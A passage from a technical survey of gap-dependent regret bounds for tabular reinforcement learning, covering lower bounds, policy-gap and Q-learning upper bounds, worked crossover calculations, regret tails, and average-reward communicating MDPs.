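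Tirinzoni and colleagues choose a state s that optimal play in M reaches and in which every optimal action of M is suboptimal in M′. They consider the event that the learner visits s about as often as an optimal policy would but rarely takes the actions that are optimal there in M′. This event is almost certain in M for any good learner. Its probability in M′ is at most of order K^(α−1), because it would mean a mistake in a fixed fraction of all episodes. The logarithm of the inverse of this probability is (1 − α) ln K, which is the evidence that the information constraint requires. The event is well defined only if all optimal policies visit s equally often.

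This condition is weaker than requiring a unique optimal action in every state. The tree has thousands of ties but satisfies it because the best path is unique. The condition fails if two optimal policies pass through different states, as in Dann and colleagues' example, where the agent can collect the extra reward in either of two halves.

Dann and colleagues proved a similar lower bound in terms of policies, without the uniqueness assumption. Their alternative problems must behave the same as M under all of M's optimal policies, since a learner can play any of these without regret. Beyond that, they require only that some policy that is not optimal in M is optimal in the alternative. Neither bound needs the ergodicity assumption made in earlier work on non-episodic problems. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) later weakened that assumption for average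 rewards.

### Problems in which the smallest gap doesn't matter

We now add another reward to the tree by giving one action at a leaf in the right half mean κ, which is at least twice the old best mean, renamed ε. The best path then turns right at the root, and the old best path becomes suboptimal. The gaps on the old path remain, so 17 choices in the left half still have a gap of ε.

Tirinzoni and colleagues proved that the value of the optimisation problem is now at most 12(1 − α) · SA/κ for every ε. The factor SA arises because the learner must still check that no other action at any leaf is worth more than κ. But it can stop checking the left half once it knows nothing there is worth as much as κ. With κ = 0.5 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the inverse gaps sum to at least 17 million, while the least regret is at most about 246,000 ln K. AMB's bound for this tree grows like SA/ε.

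The sum of inverse gaps can also be too small for the same tree. If ε is 0.01, the sum is about 1,740, or 3,470 with the factor of 2 for unit variance. But each of the 5,118 worthless leaf actions must be tried 2 ln K/κ² times, and each try adds κ to the regret, for a total of more than 20,000 ln K. So the sum of inverse gaps is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the regret that a given problem requires.

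### A regret bound with policy gaps

To confirm that such low regret is attainable, Tirinzoni and colleagues proved an upper bound for UCBVI with the simple Hoeffding bonus. Up to terms that grow more slowly with K, its expected regret is at most

```
(4H⁴SA / Γ_min) · ln(4SAHK²)
```

where Γ_min is the smallest positive policy gap. In the tree with the extra reward, Γ_min is κ − ε, which is at least κ/2, so ε has no real influence on the bound.

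The proof needs no clipping. In any episode, the learner loses either nothing or at least Γ_min. Let N be the number of episodes in which it loses something, so that its regret is at least Γ_min · N. The usual worst-case calculation, applied to these N episodes alone, shows that the regret is also at most C√N, where C is of order H²√(SA ln K). Combining the two inequalities gives

```
Γ_min · N ≤ C√N   →   √N ≤ C/Γ_min   →   regret ≤ C²/Γ_min
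```

and C² is of order H⁴SA ln K. The published proof is slightly too optimistic in one step, where it bounds the learner's overestimate by the bonuses alone. The formula for the surplus shows that errors in the estimated transitions also contribute. Including them would increase the constant and the burn-in term but would not bring back the dependence on the smallest action gap.

This bound matches the lower bound for the tree only up to powers of H, and H⁴ is 10,000 for a tree with ten levels. It can also be much worse than a bound with action gaps, as in the variation of example A where a1 sometimes leads to w and the smallest policy gap is a hundredth of Δ_min. The clipping analysis also applies to UCBVI, so on each problem UCBVI's regret is at most the smaller of the two bounds, up to logarithmic factors.

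### Solving the optimisation problem

The information constraint is an infinite set of constraints, one for each alternative problem. Tirinzoni and colleagues divide these problems into three groups. In the easiest group, the closest alternative differs from M in a single state, action and step, and a formula gives its divergence. In the second group, alternatives may change several wrong actions at once, and finding the closest one is a convex problem that standard numerical methods can solve. The remaining alternatives also change optimal actions in states that optimal play never reaches. The transitions and the values of later states are then both unknown, and because they are multiplied together, the search for the closest alternative is no longer convex.

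Leaving out some alternatives can only lower the value, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The calculation for the tree leaves out all alternatives with different transitions.

### Regret over a finite number of episodes

The lower bound holds only in the limit of large K, so it does not limit regret at any fixed K. In example A, an algorithm could take a1 and then b1 for the first billion episodes, whatever it observes, and only then start to learn. It would still be consistent, and it would have no regret on this problem during those episodes. Constant terms also don't matter in the limit, so an algorithm with a regret of 17.1 ln K plus a trillion would attain the bound. Simchowitz and Jamieson remark that their own lower bound takes effect sooner for algorithms with reasonable guarantees. If the constant c in c · K^α is polynomial in S, A and H, the bound applies once K exceeds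 a power of SAH divided by the smallest gap, with an exponent of order 1/(1 − α).

The optimisation problem also assumes that the learner already knows the best way to explore, but this depends on the rewards and transitions, which the learner has yet to discover. *Instance-Optimality in Interactive Decision Making* (Wagenmaker and Foster, 2023) uses a bandit to show how much regret this assumption can leave out. Besides ordinary arms, the bandit has N arms that give no reward. One of these reveals the best ordinary arm with a probability of more than 90% per pull, and the others show only random noise. The plan with the least regret pulls the informative arm a few times, so the lower bound is a small constant times ln K and doesn't depend on N. But the learner first has to find this arm among the N, which adds regret of order N.

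For tabular MDPs, this search adds a very large term to the regret bounds of earlier algorithms that match the lower bound in the limit. In the best general result before 2023, by Dong and Ma, the additional term is a polynomial in the number of policies, multiplied by ln K raised to a power below one. Because there are A^(SH) policies, the term that matches the lower bound dominates only after a number of episodes that is doubly exponential in S. In the small problem with 2¹⁰⁰ policies, ln K would have to exceed some power of 2¹⁰⁰.

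Wagenmaker and Foster proposed an algorithm, AE², that maintains an estimate of the problem. In each round it plays a mixture of a plan that is nearly optimal for that estimate and exploration that would reveal whether the true problem is one for which that plan is poor. Either the plan is already nearly optimal for the true problem, or the exploration soon shows that the estimate is wrong. For any ε > 0, expected regret is at most (1 + ε) times the optimal constant times ln K, plus terms that grow more slowly and are polynomial in S, A and H for tabular MDPs. *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this as the finite-time counterpart of the earlier asymptotic results.

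The theorem assumes a unique optimal policy, which, taken literally, excludes even example A, where two policies tie because they differ only in w. The number of episodes required is also still very large. The term that matches the lower bound is certain to dominate only when ln K exceeds what Wagenmaker and Foster call the allocation-estimation coefficient, roughly the number of rounds needed to learn a good plan. If this coefficient were just 50, one for each state-action pair in a problem with 10 states and 5 actions, K would have to exceed about 5 · 10²¹.

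Part of this is unavoidable. Wagenmaker and Foster proved that until ln K reaches a closely related coefficient, no algorithm can both keep its regret within a factor of two of the optimum on every problem in the class and find a nearly optimal plan with reasonable probability. The theorem doesn't rule out an algorithm that achieves such low regret without finding such a plan.

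## How large are the constants, and when does the logarithmic bound beat the square-root bound?

The lower bounds of Tirinzoni and colleagues hold in the limit of large K. For a finite number of episodes we need upper bounds, and whether a logarithmic bound is better than the worst-case bound of order √(H³SAK) depends on powers of H, constants and burn-in terms. In a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and large gaps, the logarithmic bound with the lowest power of H drops below the worst-case bound only after about 300 billion episodes, even with every constant set to 1.

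### The proved bounds

StrongEuler is model-based. Q-learning is model-free, meaning it keeps a table of action values but no estimates of the transitions. Zhang and colleagues compare the memory the two kinds of algorithm need. If transitions can differ between steps, a model-based algorithm stores on the order of S²AH numbers and a model-free one on the order of SAH. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, that is 40 million numbers versus 40,000.

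The table lists the main bounds for transitions that may change with the step. The sums run over the triples in Z_sub, n_opt and n_mul are the numbers of triples in Z_opt and Z_mul, and every entry in the third column is multiplied by log K. Simchowitz and Jamieson proved StrongEuler's bound for unchanging transitions, and Chen, Zhou and colleagues converted it to the changing case.

| Algorithm | Type | Gap terms (times log K) | Other terms |
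|---|---|---|---|
| StrongEuler | model-based | Σ H³/Δ + n_opt · H³/Δ_min | SAH⁴ · max(S, H) · log K |
| MVP | model-based | Σ H²/Δ + n_opt · H²/Δ_min | SAH⁴ · max(S, H) · log K |
| UCB-Hoeffding, 2021 bound | model-free | H⁶SA/Δ_min | – |
| UCB-Hoeffding, newer bound | model-free | Σ H⁵/Δ + n_opt · H⁵/Δ_min | SAH³ |
| UCB-Advantage | model-free | H⁵SA/Δ_min | S²AH⁹ · (log K)² |
| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage | model-free | H⁵SA/Δ_min | SAH⁷ · (log K)² |
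| Refined AMB | model-free | Σ H⁵/Δ + n_mul · H⁵/Δ_min | – |

UCB-Hoeffding is the optimistic Q-learning of Jin and colleagues, and MVP stands for Monotonic Value Propagation. There are HSA triples, so a bound of H⁶SA/Δ_min is H⁵/Δ_min per triple. The power of H per triple is 5 for UCB-Hoeffding, 4 for the two "Advantage" algorithms, 3 for StrongEuler and 2 for MVP. All of these except UCB-Hoeffding also attain the worst-case rate √(H³SAK), up to logarithms. UCB-Hoeffding's worst-case bound is √(H⁵SAK), a factor of H larger.

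### Why Q-learning has higher powers of H

UCB-Hoeffding uses the same learning rate as AMB, which makes old targets fade quickly. After n visits, only about the last n/H targets effectively count, so the random error is that of n/H samples that can each vary by H. The bonus therefore has to be as large as √(H³/n). A model-based algorithm avoids this problem because it can combine all n observed transitions with its latest value estimates.

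Kunhe Yang, Lin Yang and Simon Du proved in 2021 that UCB-Hoeffding has logarithmic regret, the first such result for a model-free algorithm. Two algorithms newer than UCB-Hoeffding already had better worst-case bounds because they waste less data. Both split the next state's value into a reference value and an advantage, which here means the difference between the current estimate and the reference. Once the estimate for a state is accurate to within about β, the algorithm fixes the reference for that state. A fixed reference doesn't go out of date, so the learner can average it over all past visits. Only the advantage needs weights that quickly discount older visits, and its random error is small because the advantage itself is small.

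Zheng, Zhang and Xue (2025), in *Gap-Dependent Bounds for Q-Learning Using Reference-Advantage Decomposition*, proved logarithmic bounds for these two algorithms. Both bounds on expected regret contain the same gap term and differ in the second term:

```
gap term, both algorithms:   (Var_max + β²H) · H³SA/Δ_min · log(SAT)

UCB-Advantage:               + H⁸S²A/β² · log(SAT) · log T
Q-EarlySettled-Advantage:    + H⁷SA/β · log²(SAT)
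```

where Var_max ≤ H² is the largest variance of the next state's optimal value. A main difficulty in the proof is that the learner fixes the reference only later, at a value that depends on data it has yet to see. The random errors then don't average to zero given the past. Zheng and colleagues replace the final reference in the proof by a surrogate that depends only on earlier episodes, and bound the cost of the replacement separately.

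The table uses the β values originally chosen for the worst case, 1/√H for UCB-Advantage and 1 for Q-EarlySettled-Advantage. A larger β can be much better when gaps are large. Zheng and colleagues recommend √(Var_max/H) if the learner knows Var_max. With H = 10 and Var_max = 100, this choice doubles UCB-Advantage's gap term and makes its other term a hundred times smaller. If transitions are deterministic, Var_max is zero, and β of order H · Δ_min^(1/3) gives Q-EarlySettled-Advantage regret of order H⁶SA/Δ_min^(1/3), up to logarithms. But a learner seldom knows Δ_min in advance, and the paper also assumes deterministic rewards.

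### A bound for Q-learning in the individual gaps

All of these Q-learning bounds multiply 1/Δ_min by the total number of triples, so a single small gap makes the whole bound large. This happens because the proof adds up the overestimates of all state-action pairs and bounds the total by the case in which the learner visits every pair equally often. But a good learner's visits are very uneven, because it takes each wrong action only about log T times.

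Zhang and colleagues therefore treated the two groups separately, and got a bound in the individual gaps for UCB-Hoeffding without changing the algorithm. Suppose that the learner takes a wrong action a in state s at step h in N episodes. Because it is optimistic, its estimate for a is at least Δ too high each time, so ΔN is at most the sum of these overestimates. With L for the logarithm, that sum satisfies

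```
Δ · N ≤ 16·√(H³ · N · L) + H + E
```

where E is the part of the overestimates that comes from step h + 1. The square root is at most ΔN/2 + 128H³L/Δ, so

```
Δ · N ≤ 256·H³L/Δ + 2H + 2E
```

This is the bandit bound, apart from the factor H³ and the term E. To bound E, we work backwards from the last step, so that the number of wrong choices at later steps is already under control when we reach step h. Optimal choices at later steps need another argument, because the learner makes them again and again. Their overestimates matter here only if they feed into a wrong choice at step h, so their total weight is at most M, the number of wrong choices at that step. If n_t is the number of optimal pairs at step t, they add at most about √(H³ · n_t · M · L). And M is at most the regret from step h divided by Δ_min,h, the smallest gap at that step. Solving for the regret once more gives the bound

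```
E[Regret] ≤ constant · [ Σ_{Δ_h(s,a) > 0} H⁵/Δ_h(s, a)
                         + Σ_h H³ · (Σ_{t>h} √n_t)² / Δ_min,h ] · log(SAT)  +  constant · SAH³
```

The table entry is a simpler and slightly weaker version. If the problem has only one wrong choice and it occurs at the last step, the new bound is of order H⁵/Δ_min, smaller than the 2021 bound by a factor of HSA. If all gaps are equal, the two bounds have the same order.

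The proof can't reuse StrongEuler's surpluses directly. In Q-learning, the stored value mixes next-state estimates from many earlier episodes, but the surplus subtracts the current estimate. The difference between old and current estimates would add an error to every surplus.

### How the variance reduces H³ to H²

MVP works much like StrongEuler. Its better bound comes mainly from how Chen, Zhou and colleagues add up the variances.

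The variance Var_h(s, a) in StrongEuler's surplus bound can be of order H² at any single step, but the sum of the variances over an episode averages at most about H². StrongEuler's worst-case bound uses this fact, but its gap terms don't, so they contain a factor of H² for the variance and another factor of H.

When Chen, Zhou and colleagues sum the inequality between a wrong action's gap and the later surpluses over all visits, each surplus counts up to H times, which gives StrongEuler's H³. To get a better bound, they multiply each visit's inequality by the variance at that visit before adding. A surplus at a later step then counts with a total weight equal to the sum of the variances on the way to it. If W is an upper bound on that sum, then up to smaller terms

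```
Σ Var_h(s,a) · Δ_h(s,a) · n_h(s,a)  ≤  W · R,     where R = Σ √( Var_h(s,a) · n_h(s,a) · L )
```

As in the argument without weights, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives R ≤ W · Σ L/Δ, and the regret is at most of order R. The single factor W replaces the separate factors H and H².

MVP's analysis still clips the surpluses of optimal actions, but with a higher threshold where the variance is higher. StrongEuler's analysis ignores any surplus below Δ_min/(2H) at every step. MVP's analysis instead divides a total of about Δ_min among the steps, roughly in proportion to their variances. A surplus of √(Var · L/n) that is ignored below a threshold θ adds at most 2 · Var · L/θ in total. If θ is proportional to Var · Δ_min/H², the variance cancels, and each optimal action adds about H²L/Δ_min.

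### Why rarely visited states matter

The sum W applies only to the episodes that visit one particular state. Chen, Zhou and colleagues define the conditional total variance as the maximum, over all policies, states s and steps h, of the expected sum of variances over an episode, given that the episode visits s at step h.

For a state that the agent rarely visits, the conditional total variance can be far above H². Suppose that an agent waits in one state, and at every step the episode ends with a reward of H with probability 1/4, ends with no reward with probability 1/4, and otherwise continues. If the episode is still going after the last step, the agent gets H/2. The waiting state is always worth H/2, and the variance at each step is H²/8, which is 50 for H = 20. Most episodes end soon, so the variances sum to only about 100 on average. But about one episode in 500,000 is still waiting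 at step 20, and in that episode they sum to 1,000. The conditional total variance can be of order H³. It is at most of order H² · log(1/p) if the agent either can't reach a state and action at all or, whatever its policy, reaches them with probability at least p.

Very rare episodes hardly affect a learner that plays only K of them. In the waiting example, the longest wait in 1,000 episodes is typically about 10 steps, and the variances then sum to about 500. Chen, Zhou and colleagues show that, with high probability, no episode among K has a total variance much above H² log K. The regret of MVP is therefore at most of order

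```
[ Σ_{Δ_h(s,a) > 0} min(H² log K, V_c)/Δ_h(s,a)  +  |Z_opt| · min(H², V_c)/Δ_min
  + SAH⁴ · max(S, H) ] · log K
```

where V_c is the conditional total variance. The table leaves out the extra log K in the first term. The proof puts a constant of 160 in front of H² log K, so this cap falls below H³ only when episodes have thousands of steps. For shorter episodes, V_c itself has to be small if the bound is to improve on H³.

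Chen, Zhou and colleagues also proved a lower bound that shows why the average total variance would not be enough. Choose a variance L between 1 and H², and a set of gaps that are all below √L. In their problem, the agent spends most episodes in a main state where it has no decision to make. At each step it leaves with probability 1/(LH) for one of S bandit states, takes one of A actions there, and gets a reward of √L or nothing, each with probability close to 1/2. The average total variance is at most a constant, because an episode reaches a bandit state with probability at most 1/L. Yet for every algorithm, some arrangement of the gaps gives regret of at least order

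```
Σ_{Δ > 0} L/Δ · ln K
```

For L = 100, H = 10, S = 10 and a gap of 0.5, the best action gives reward 10 with probability 0.50 and a wrong one with probability 0.45. By the Lai–Robbins bound, a good learner has to take each wrong action about 200 log n times in n visits to a bandit state, losing 0.5 each time. But it reaches a given bandit state at a given step only once in 10,000 episodes, so after a million episodes it has been there about 100 times, far too few to tell the actions apart. With three wrong actions, the logarithmic phase in this state begins at about 50 million episodes.

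The lower bound matches the sum over wrong actions in MVP's bound, up to logarithmic factors. The term |Z_opt| · H²/Δ_min has no matching lower bound. Simchowitz and Jamieson proved only that the regret of optimistic algorithms must include a term of order S/Δ_min.

### A worked crossover

Take a problem with S = 10 states, A = 4 actions and H = 10 steps, in which every positive gap is 0.5 and each state has one optimal action at each step. Of the 400 triples, 300 are in Z_sub and 100 in Z_opt. We set all constants to 1 and replace every logarithm by ln K. For MVP this gives

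```
wrong actions:     300 · 10² / 0.5  =  60,000
optimal actions:   100 · 10² / 0.5  =  20,000
worst-case bound:  √(H³SAK) = √(40,000 · K) = 200·√K

80,000 · ln K = 200·√K   →   √K = 400 · ln K   →   K ≈ 5 · 10⁷
```

The worst-case benchmark in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is also capped at HK, but here the cap matters only below K = 400, which is far too early to affect the comparison.

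The burn-in term changes the result completely. SAH⁴ · max(S, H) is 4 million, or fifty times the gap terms, and the bounds now cross at

```
4,080,000 · ln K = 200·√K   →   K ≈ 3 · 10¹¹
```

The table repeats the calculation for the other algorithms, comparing each with 200√K. The "Advantage" algorithms have Var_max = H² and the β values used above.

| Algorithm | Gap terms | Other terms | Crossover, gap terms only | Crossover, all terms |
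|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVP | 80,000 ln K | 4 million · ln K | 5 · 10⁷ | 3 · 10¹¹ |
| StrongEuler | 800,000 ln K | 4 million · ln K | 8 · 10⁹ | 4 · 10¹¹ |
| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage | 8.8 million · ln K | 400 million · (ln K)² | 1.5 · 10¹² | 1.5 · 10¹⁹ |
| UCB-Advantage | 8.1 million · ln K | 400 billion · (ln K)² | 1.3 · 10¹² | 5 · 10²⁵ |
| UCB-Hoeffding, newer bound | 66 million · ln K | 40,000 | 1.1 · 10¹⁴ | 1.1 · 10¹⁴ |

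MVP's gap terms are ten times smaller than StrongEuler's, but the full bounds cross the worst-case bound at nearly the same point because the burn-in terms are equal. Similarly, UCB-Advantage has a much better gap term than UCB-Hoeffding, yet its full bound takes far longer to become useful. So when comparing two logarithmic bounds on a problem of moderate size, the gap-independent term often matters more than the gap term. In this problem, MVP's gap terms exceed its burn-in term only if the gaps are below 0.01, so halving larger gaps hardly changes the bound.

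The worst-case bound already guarantees very good play by the time the logarithmic bound becomes smaller. At 3 · 10¹¹ episodes, 200√K works out to an average loss of less than 0.0004 per episode. A wrong action loses 0.5, so on average the learner makes at most one mistake in about 1,300 episodes.

The real constants are much larger than 1. Chen, Zhou and colleagues' proof gives 48,600 for the terms from wrong actions, 21,600 for those from optimal actions and 270,000 for the main burn-in term, which also has a second logarithmic factor. With these numbers and a failure probability of order 1/K, the bound for our small problem stays above HK, the largest possible regret, for about the first 10¹⁴ episodes. Constants like these come from proofs that round up generously at every step, so they are a poor guide to how the algorithm performs. Such a bound does establish how regret grows in the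 long run and which properties of the problem it depends on.

### What simulations show

Zhang and colleagues ran UCB-Hoeffding, the original AMB, and their two modifications of AMB on small random problems. They chose each reward at random between 0 and 1 and drew each next-state distribution uniformly from all possible ones. They used four problem sizes, from 3 states, 3 actions and 2 steps (100,000 episodes) to 15 states, 10 actions and 10 steps (20 million episodes). For each size they generated one problem and ran each algorithm on it ten times. They plotted regret divided by log(K + 1), which levels off if regret grows logarithmically.

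The curves flattened for every algorithm except the original AMB. UCB-Hoeffding had the lowest regret overall. Refined AMB and ULCB-Hoeffding performed about equally well, and both did better than the original AMB.

Regret thus became roughly logarithmic long before theory guarantees it. In the largest problem, the gap terms of UCB-Hoeffding's bound would be about 2 · 10⁹ even if every gap and every constant were 1. That is about ten times the most any learner can lose in 20 million episodes of 10 steps, which is 2 · 10⁸. The ranking of the algorithms also differs from the ranking of their bounds. Both Refined AMB's and UCB-Hoeffding's bounds have the same sum over wrong actions, but UCB-Hoeffding's also has a term for optimal choices. Refined AMB's bound has no such term here because exact ties have probability zero in random problems.

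In the experiment, however, Zhang and colleagues replaced the logarithm inside the theoretical bonuses with 1. In the largest problem, with a failure probability of 5%, that logarithm would be about 28, so the theoretical bonuses would be at least five times larger. Smaller bonuses make a learner settle on an action sooner, but they raise the risk that the action is wrong, and ten runs on one problem would probably not reveal a rare failure. The original AMB used bonuses twice as large as those of the other algorithms, which may explain part of its higher regret. The experiment included no model-based algorithm, so it doesn't show whether MVP's better bound leads to lower regret in practice.

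### The whole distribution of regret

Most of these bounds limit either the expected regret or a single point of its distribution, such as the level that regret stays below with probability 1 − δ. Neither kind shows how bad the worst runs are. This matters because an algorithm that explores just enough to have the lowest expected regret has a small chance of settling permanently on a wrong action. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, by Sajad Khodadadian and Mehrdad Moharrami, describes a 2024 result by Fan and Glynn for bandits. Algorithms tuned to reach the Lai–Robbins bound can have extremely heavy tails, with far more probability on very large regret than a normal distribution would have.

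Khodadadian and Moharrami studied a version of UCBVI that explores more. Usual bonuses are of order H · √(log(SAHK)/n) after n visits. Theirs are

```
bonus = (steps left after this one) · √( (0.35·S + μK^α) / n )
```

where μ > 0 and α between 0 and 1 are chosen in advance. They call this schedule K-dependent. A K-independent schedule uses the number of the current episode in place of K, so the learner needn't know how long it will play.

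For the K-dependent schedule, the probability that regret reaches x has two regimes, apart from logarithmic factors:

```
P(Regret ≥ x) ≤ exp( −x² / (H³K) )    for x from the baseline up to about H^(3/2) · K^((1+α)/2)
P(Regret ≥ x) ≤ exp( −K^α )           for larger x
```

The baseline is of order H³SA(S + K^α)/Δ_min, and it also bounds the expected regret. The proof outline in the same paper gives H⁶ instead of H³, so the power of H is less certain than the rest. In the first regime, the probability falls as fast as the tail of a normal distribution with a width of about √(H³K). Beyond it, the bound stops falling, because exp(−K^α) is roughly the probability that the estimated transitions are badly wrong at some point, and the proof doesn't control the regret when that happens.

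With the K-independent schedule, the bound keeps falling like exp(−(x/H)^α). Khodadadian and Moharrami prove this by ignoring the first x/H episodes, which together add at most x to the regret. The estimates then have to be accurate only in later episodes, when the bonuses are larger.

The parameter α sets how much extra expected regret the learner accepts in exchange for a lower probability of bad estimates. Take K = 10¹⁰, α = 1/4 and μ = 1 in the problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps. Then K^α is about 316 and ln K is 23, so the bound on expected regret is roughly 14 times larger than it would be with ln K in place of K^α. In return, the probability of bad estimates is at most about 10⁻²⁶², compared with about 10⁻¹⁰ for an algorithm that sets its failure probability to 1/K. The ratio between the two regret bounds rises with K, because for any fixed α > 0 the bound grows like K^α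 rather than logarithmically.

Khodadadian and Moharrami prove a similar result for optimistic Q-learning with a K-dependent bonus. Their baseline is of order H⁶SA(log(SAHK) + K^α)/Δ_min, with a constant of about 8,800. With α = 1/4, μ = 1 and gaps of 0.5, it stays above the largest possible regret in the same small problem until about 3 · 10¹⁴ episodes, compared with about 10⁸ for the version of UCBVI.

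## What replaces the gap when there are no episodes?

Every bound so far relies on episodes, which return the agent to a starting state after H steps. A server that routes requests or a controller that runs a power plant gets no such resets. The average-reward setting models these problems as one endless run and measures regret after T steps. An agent that ends up in a bad state has to find its own way out. Backward induction also has no last step to start from, so V*_h(s) doesn't exist and the gap needs a new definition.

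### Gain, bias and the Bellman gap

The gain of a policy is the average reward per step that it collects in the long run, and g* is the highest gain of any policy. The bias of a state is the total extra reward, beyond the gain at every step, that the policy collects because it starts there. A state with a high bias gives the agent a head start. The optimal gain and bias satisfy a version of Bellman's equation:

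```
g* + b*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) · b*(s') ]
```

Here b* plays the part of V*. Adding the same number to all biases changes nothing, so only differences between states matter. The Bellman gap is the amount by which an action falls short of the maximum:

```
Δ*(s, a) = g* + b*(s) − r(s, a) − Σ_s' P(s' | s, a) · b*(s')
```

Example D, from *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* by Victor Boone and Odalric-Ambrym Maillard, has two states, which we call home and away. Rewards are 0 or 1, with the following means.

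| State | Action | Mean reward | Next state | Bellman gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | stay | 2/3 | home | 0 |
| home | leave | 1/3 | away | 1/3 |
| away | return | 2/3 | home | 0 |

Staying forever is optimal, so the optimal average reward is g* = 2/3, and both states have the same bias. A round trip earns a total reward of 1 in two steps, while staying earns 4/3, so the gap of leaving is 1/3.

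If the reward for returning were only 0.2, the bias of away would be about 0.47 lower than that of home, and the gap of leaving would rise to 0.8, even though the reward for leaving would be unchanged. The Bellman gap therefore depends on an action's later consequences, as the episodic gap does.

The episodic gap and the Bellman gap are equal when both exist. We can turn an episodic problem into an endless one by treating each pair of state and step as a single state and letting step H lead to the start of the next episode. The gain is then the average of V*_1 over initial states, divided by H. The bias of s at step h is V*_h(s) − (H − h + 1) · g*, and the Bellman gap is Δ_h(s, a).

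### Regret is still a sum of gaps

Regret after T steps is T · g* minus the expected total reward. The definition of the gap lets us write each reward as g* minus the gap, plus the bias of the current state, minus the expected bias of the next one. When we add up all the steps, the biases cancel except at the two ends of the run:

```
Regret(T) = E[ Δ*(s_1, a_1) + … + Δ*(s_T, a_T) ]  −  b*(s_1)  +  E[ b*(s_{T+1}) ]
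```

Regret thus equals the expected sum of the Bellman gaps, up to an error of at most the span of b*, the difference between its highest and lowest values. The identity was exact in the episodic setting, but here the run can stop before a mistake has had its full effect. If returning gives a reward of 0.2 and the agent leaves home at the last step, it loses only 1/3 compared with g*, not the full gap of 0.8, because it never has to return.

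The error doesn't grow with T. Logarithmic regret therefore again means that the learner takes wrong actions only about ln T times.

### Ergodic and communicating problems

The diameter D, the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart, is

```
D = max over s ≠ s'  of  min over π  of  E_π[ steps from s to s' ]
```

An MDP is communicating if D is finite, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. With rewards between 0 and 1, the span of b* is at most D, because an agent in the worst state can travel to the best one and lose at most 1 unit of reward per step on the way.

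Ergodicity is a much stronger condition, since it requires every policy to keep visiting every state. Example D is communicating, with a diameter of 1, but it isn't ergodic, because an agent that always stays never visits the other state.

In an ergodic problem, optimal play passes through all states, so each test of a wrong action adds only its gap to the regret. In a communicating problem, the learner may have to take other wrong actions to reach the state where it wants to run the test, and their gaps also add to the regret.

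### The optimal constant for ergodic problems

The first results therefore concerned ergodic problems. In 1988 Rajeev Agrawal and colleagues extended the Lai–Robbins theorem to them by treating every policy as one arm of a bandit. There are so many policies that their algorithm needs an enormous number of steps before its guarantee means anything. Apostolos Burnetas and Michael Katehakis replaced policies by state-action pairs in 1997. They proved that every consistent algorithm on an ergodic problem satisfies

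```
liminf_{T→∞}  Regret(T) / ln T  ≥  Σ_{Δ*(s,a) > 0}  Δ*(s, a) / C(s, a)
```

and they gave an algorithm that attains this constant. It computes an index for each action, as UCB does, and plays the action with the highest one. C(s, a) is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence by which the rewards and transitions of (s, a) have to change before a looks better than the best action in s.

In a bandit, only a change in mean reward can close the gap, but in an MDP a slightly higher chance of reaching a state with a high bias can also close it. A shift in probability of about Δ* divided by the span of b* is enough, and the divergence this shift produces may be as small as the square of its size, so each term in the sum is at most of order (1 + span)²/Δ*. The H²/Δ in Simchowitz and Jamieson's episodic lower bound arises for the same reason, since values there can differ by up to H.

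In 2007 Ambuj Tewari and Peter Bartlett gave a simpler, optimistic algorithm for the same kind of problem, with a regret bound of this inverse-gap form. Their constant is larger than the optimal one, but unlike the algorithm of Burnetas and Katehakis, theirs doesn't require knowing beforehand which transitions are possible.

Boone and Maillard later weakened the condition, showing that the formula holds as long as some optimal policy keeps visiting every state, even if other policies don't.

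### UCRL2 and the diameter

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, dropped ergodicity and assumed only a finite diameter. Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps the set of MDPs that are plausible given the data. In each phase, it finds the policy with the highest gain in any of these MDPs and plays it until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. Its regret is of order DS√(AT), up to logarithms, and no algorithm can do better than order √(DSAT) in the worst case.

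UCRL2 also has a logarithmic bound for finite T. Let G be the difference in gain between the best policy and the best of the suboptimal ones. The leading term of the expected regret is of order

```
D²S²A · ln T / G
```

and a further term, which doesn't grow with T, covers phases that are too short for a policy's average loss to show. The main term follows as in the policy-gap bound of Tirinzoni and colleagues. Over L steps with suboptimal policies, the learner loses about G · L, but at most about DS√(AL ln T), and together these limit the loss to the term above.

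G, like the smallest policy gap in an episodic problem, can be far smaller than any Bellman gap, because a mistake in a rarely visited state hardly lowers a policy's gain. In example D, G is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, and the leading term with all constants set to 1 is 48 ln T. The best possible constant multiplying ln T for this problem is about 2.6.

For some time, work on the exact constant was limited to ergodic problems. In 2018 Jungseul Ok and colleagues studied problems with a known structure, where data about one state-action pair also give information about others. They derived a lower bound for any such structure and an algorithm that matches it. If nearby states and actions have similar rewards and transitions, the constant need not grow with S or A. In 2021 Damianos Tranos and Alexandre Proutiere studied problems that need not be ergodic, but only those with deterministic transitions.

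### The lower bound for communicating problems

Boone and Maillard settled the general case in January 2025. For every communicating MDP M, the regret of a consistent algorithm is at least K(M) · ln T, apart from terms that grow more slowly. As in the episodic bound of Tirinzoni and colleagues, K(M) is the cost of the cheapest sufficient exploration:

```
minimise     Σ_{s,a}  μ(s, a) · Δ*(s, a)

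subject to   Σ_{s,a}  μ(s, a) · KL(s, a)  ≥  1                  for every confusing problem M′

             Σ_a μ(s, a) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) · μ(s′, a′)   for every state s
```

where μ(s, a) is the number of visits divided by ln T, and KL(s, a) is the divergence between M and M′ at that pair. A confusing problem has none of M's optimal policies among its own, and it agrees with M on all optimal pairs, which are the pairs that some optimal policy plays again and again forever.

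A pair can have a gap of zero without being optimal in this sense. In example D, returning home has a gap of zero, but an optimal agent never leaves home. A confusing problem may therefore change the rewards of both "leave" and "return", as long as the round trip averages more than 2/3 per step. If the learner knows the transitions, the closest such problem raises the mean of leaving from 0.33 to 0.54 and that of returning from 0.67 to 0.80. Each round trip contributes a divergence of 0.130 between the two problems, so the learner needs about 7.7 ln T round trips to rule out the confusing one. Each trip adds 1/3 to the regret, which gives K(M) ≈ 2.6.

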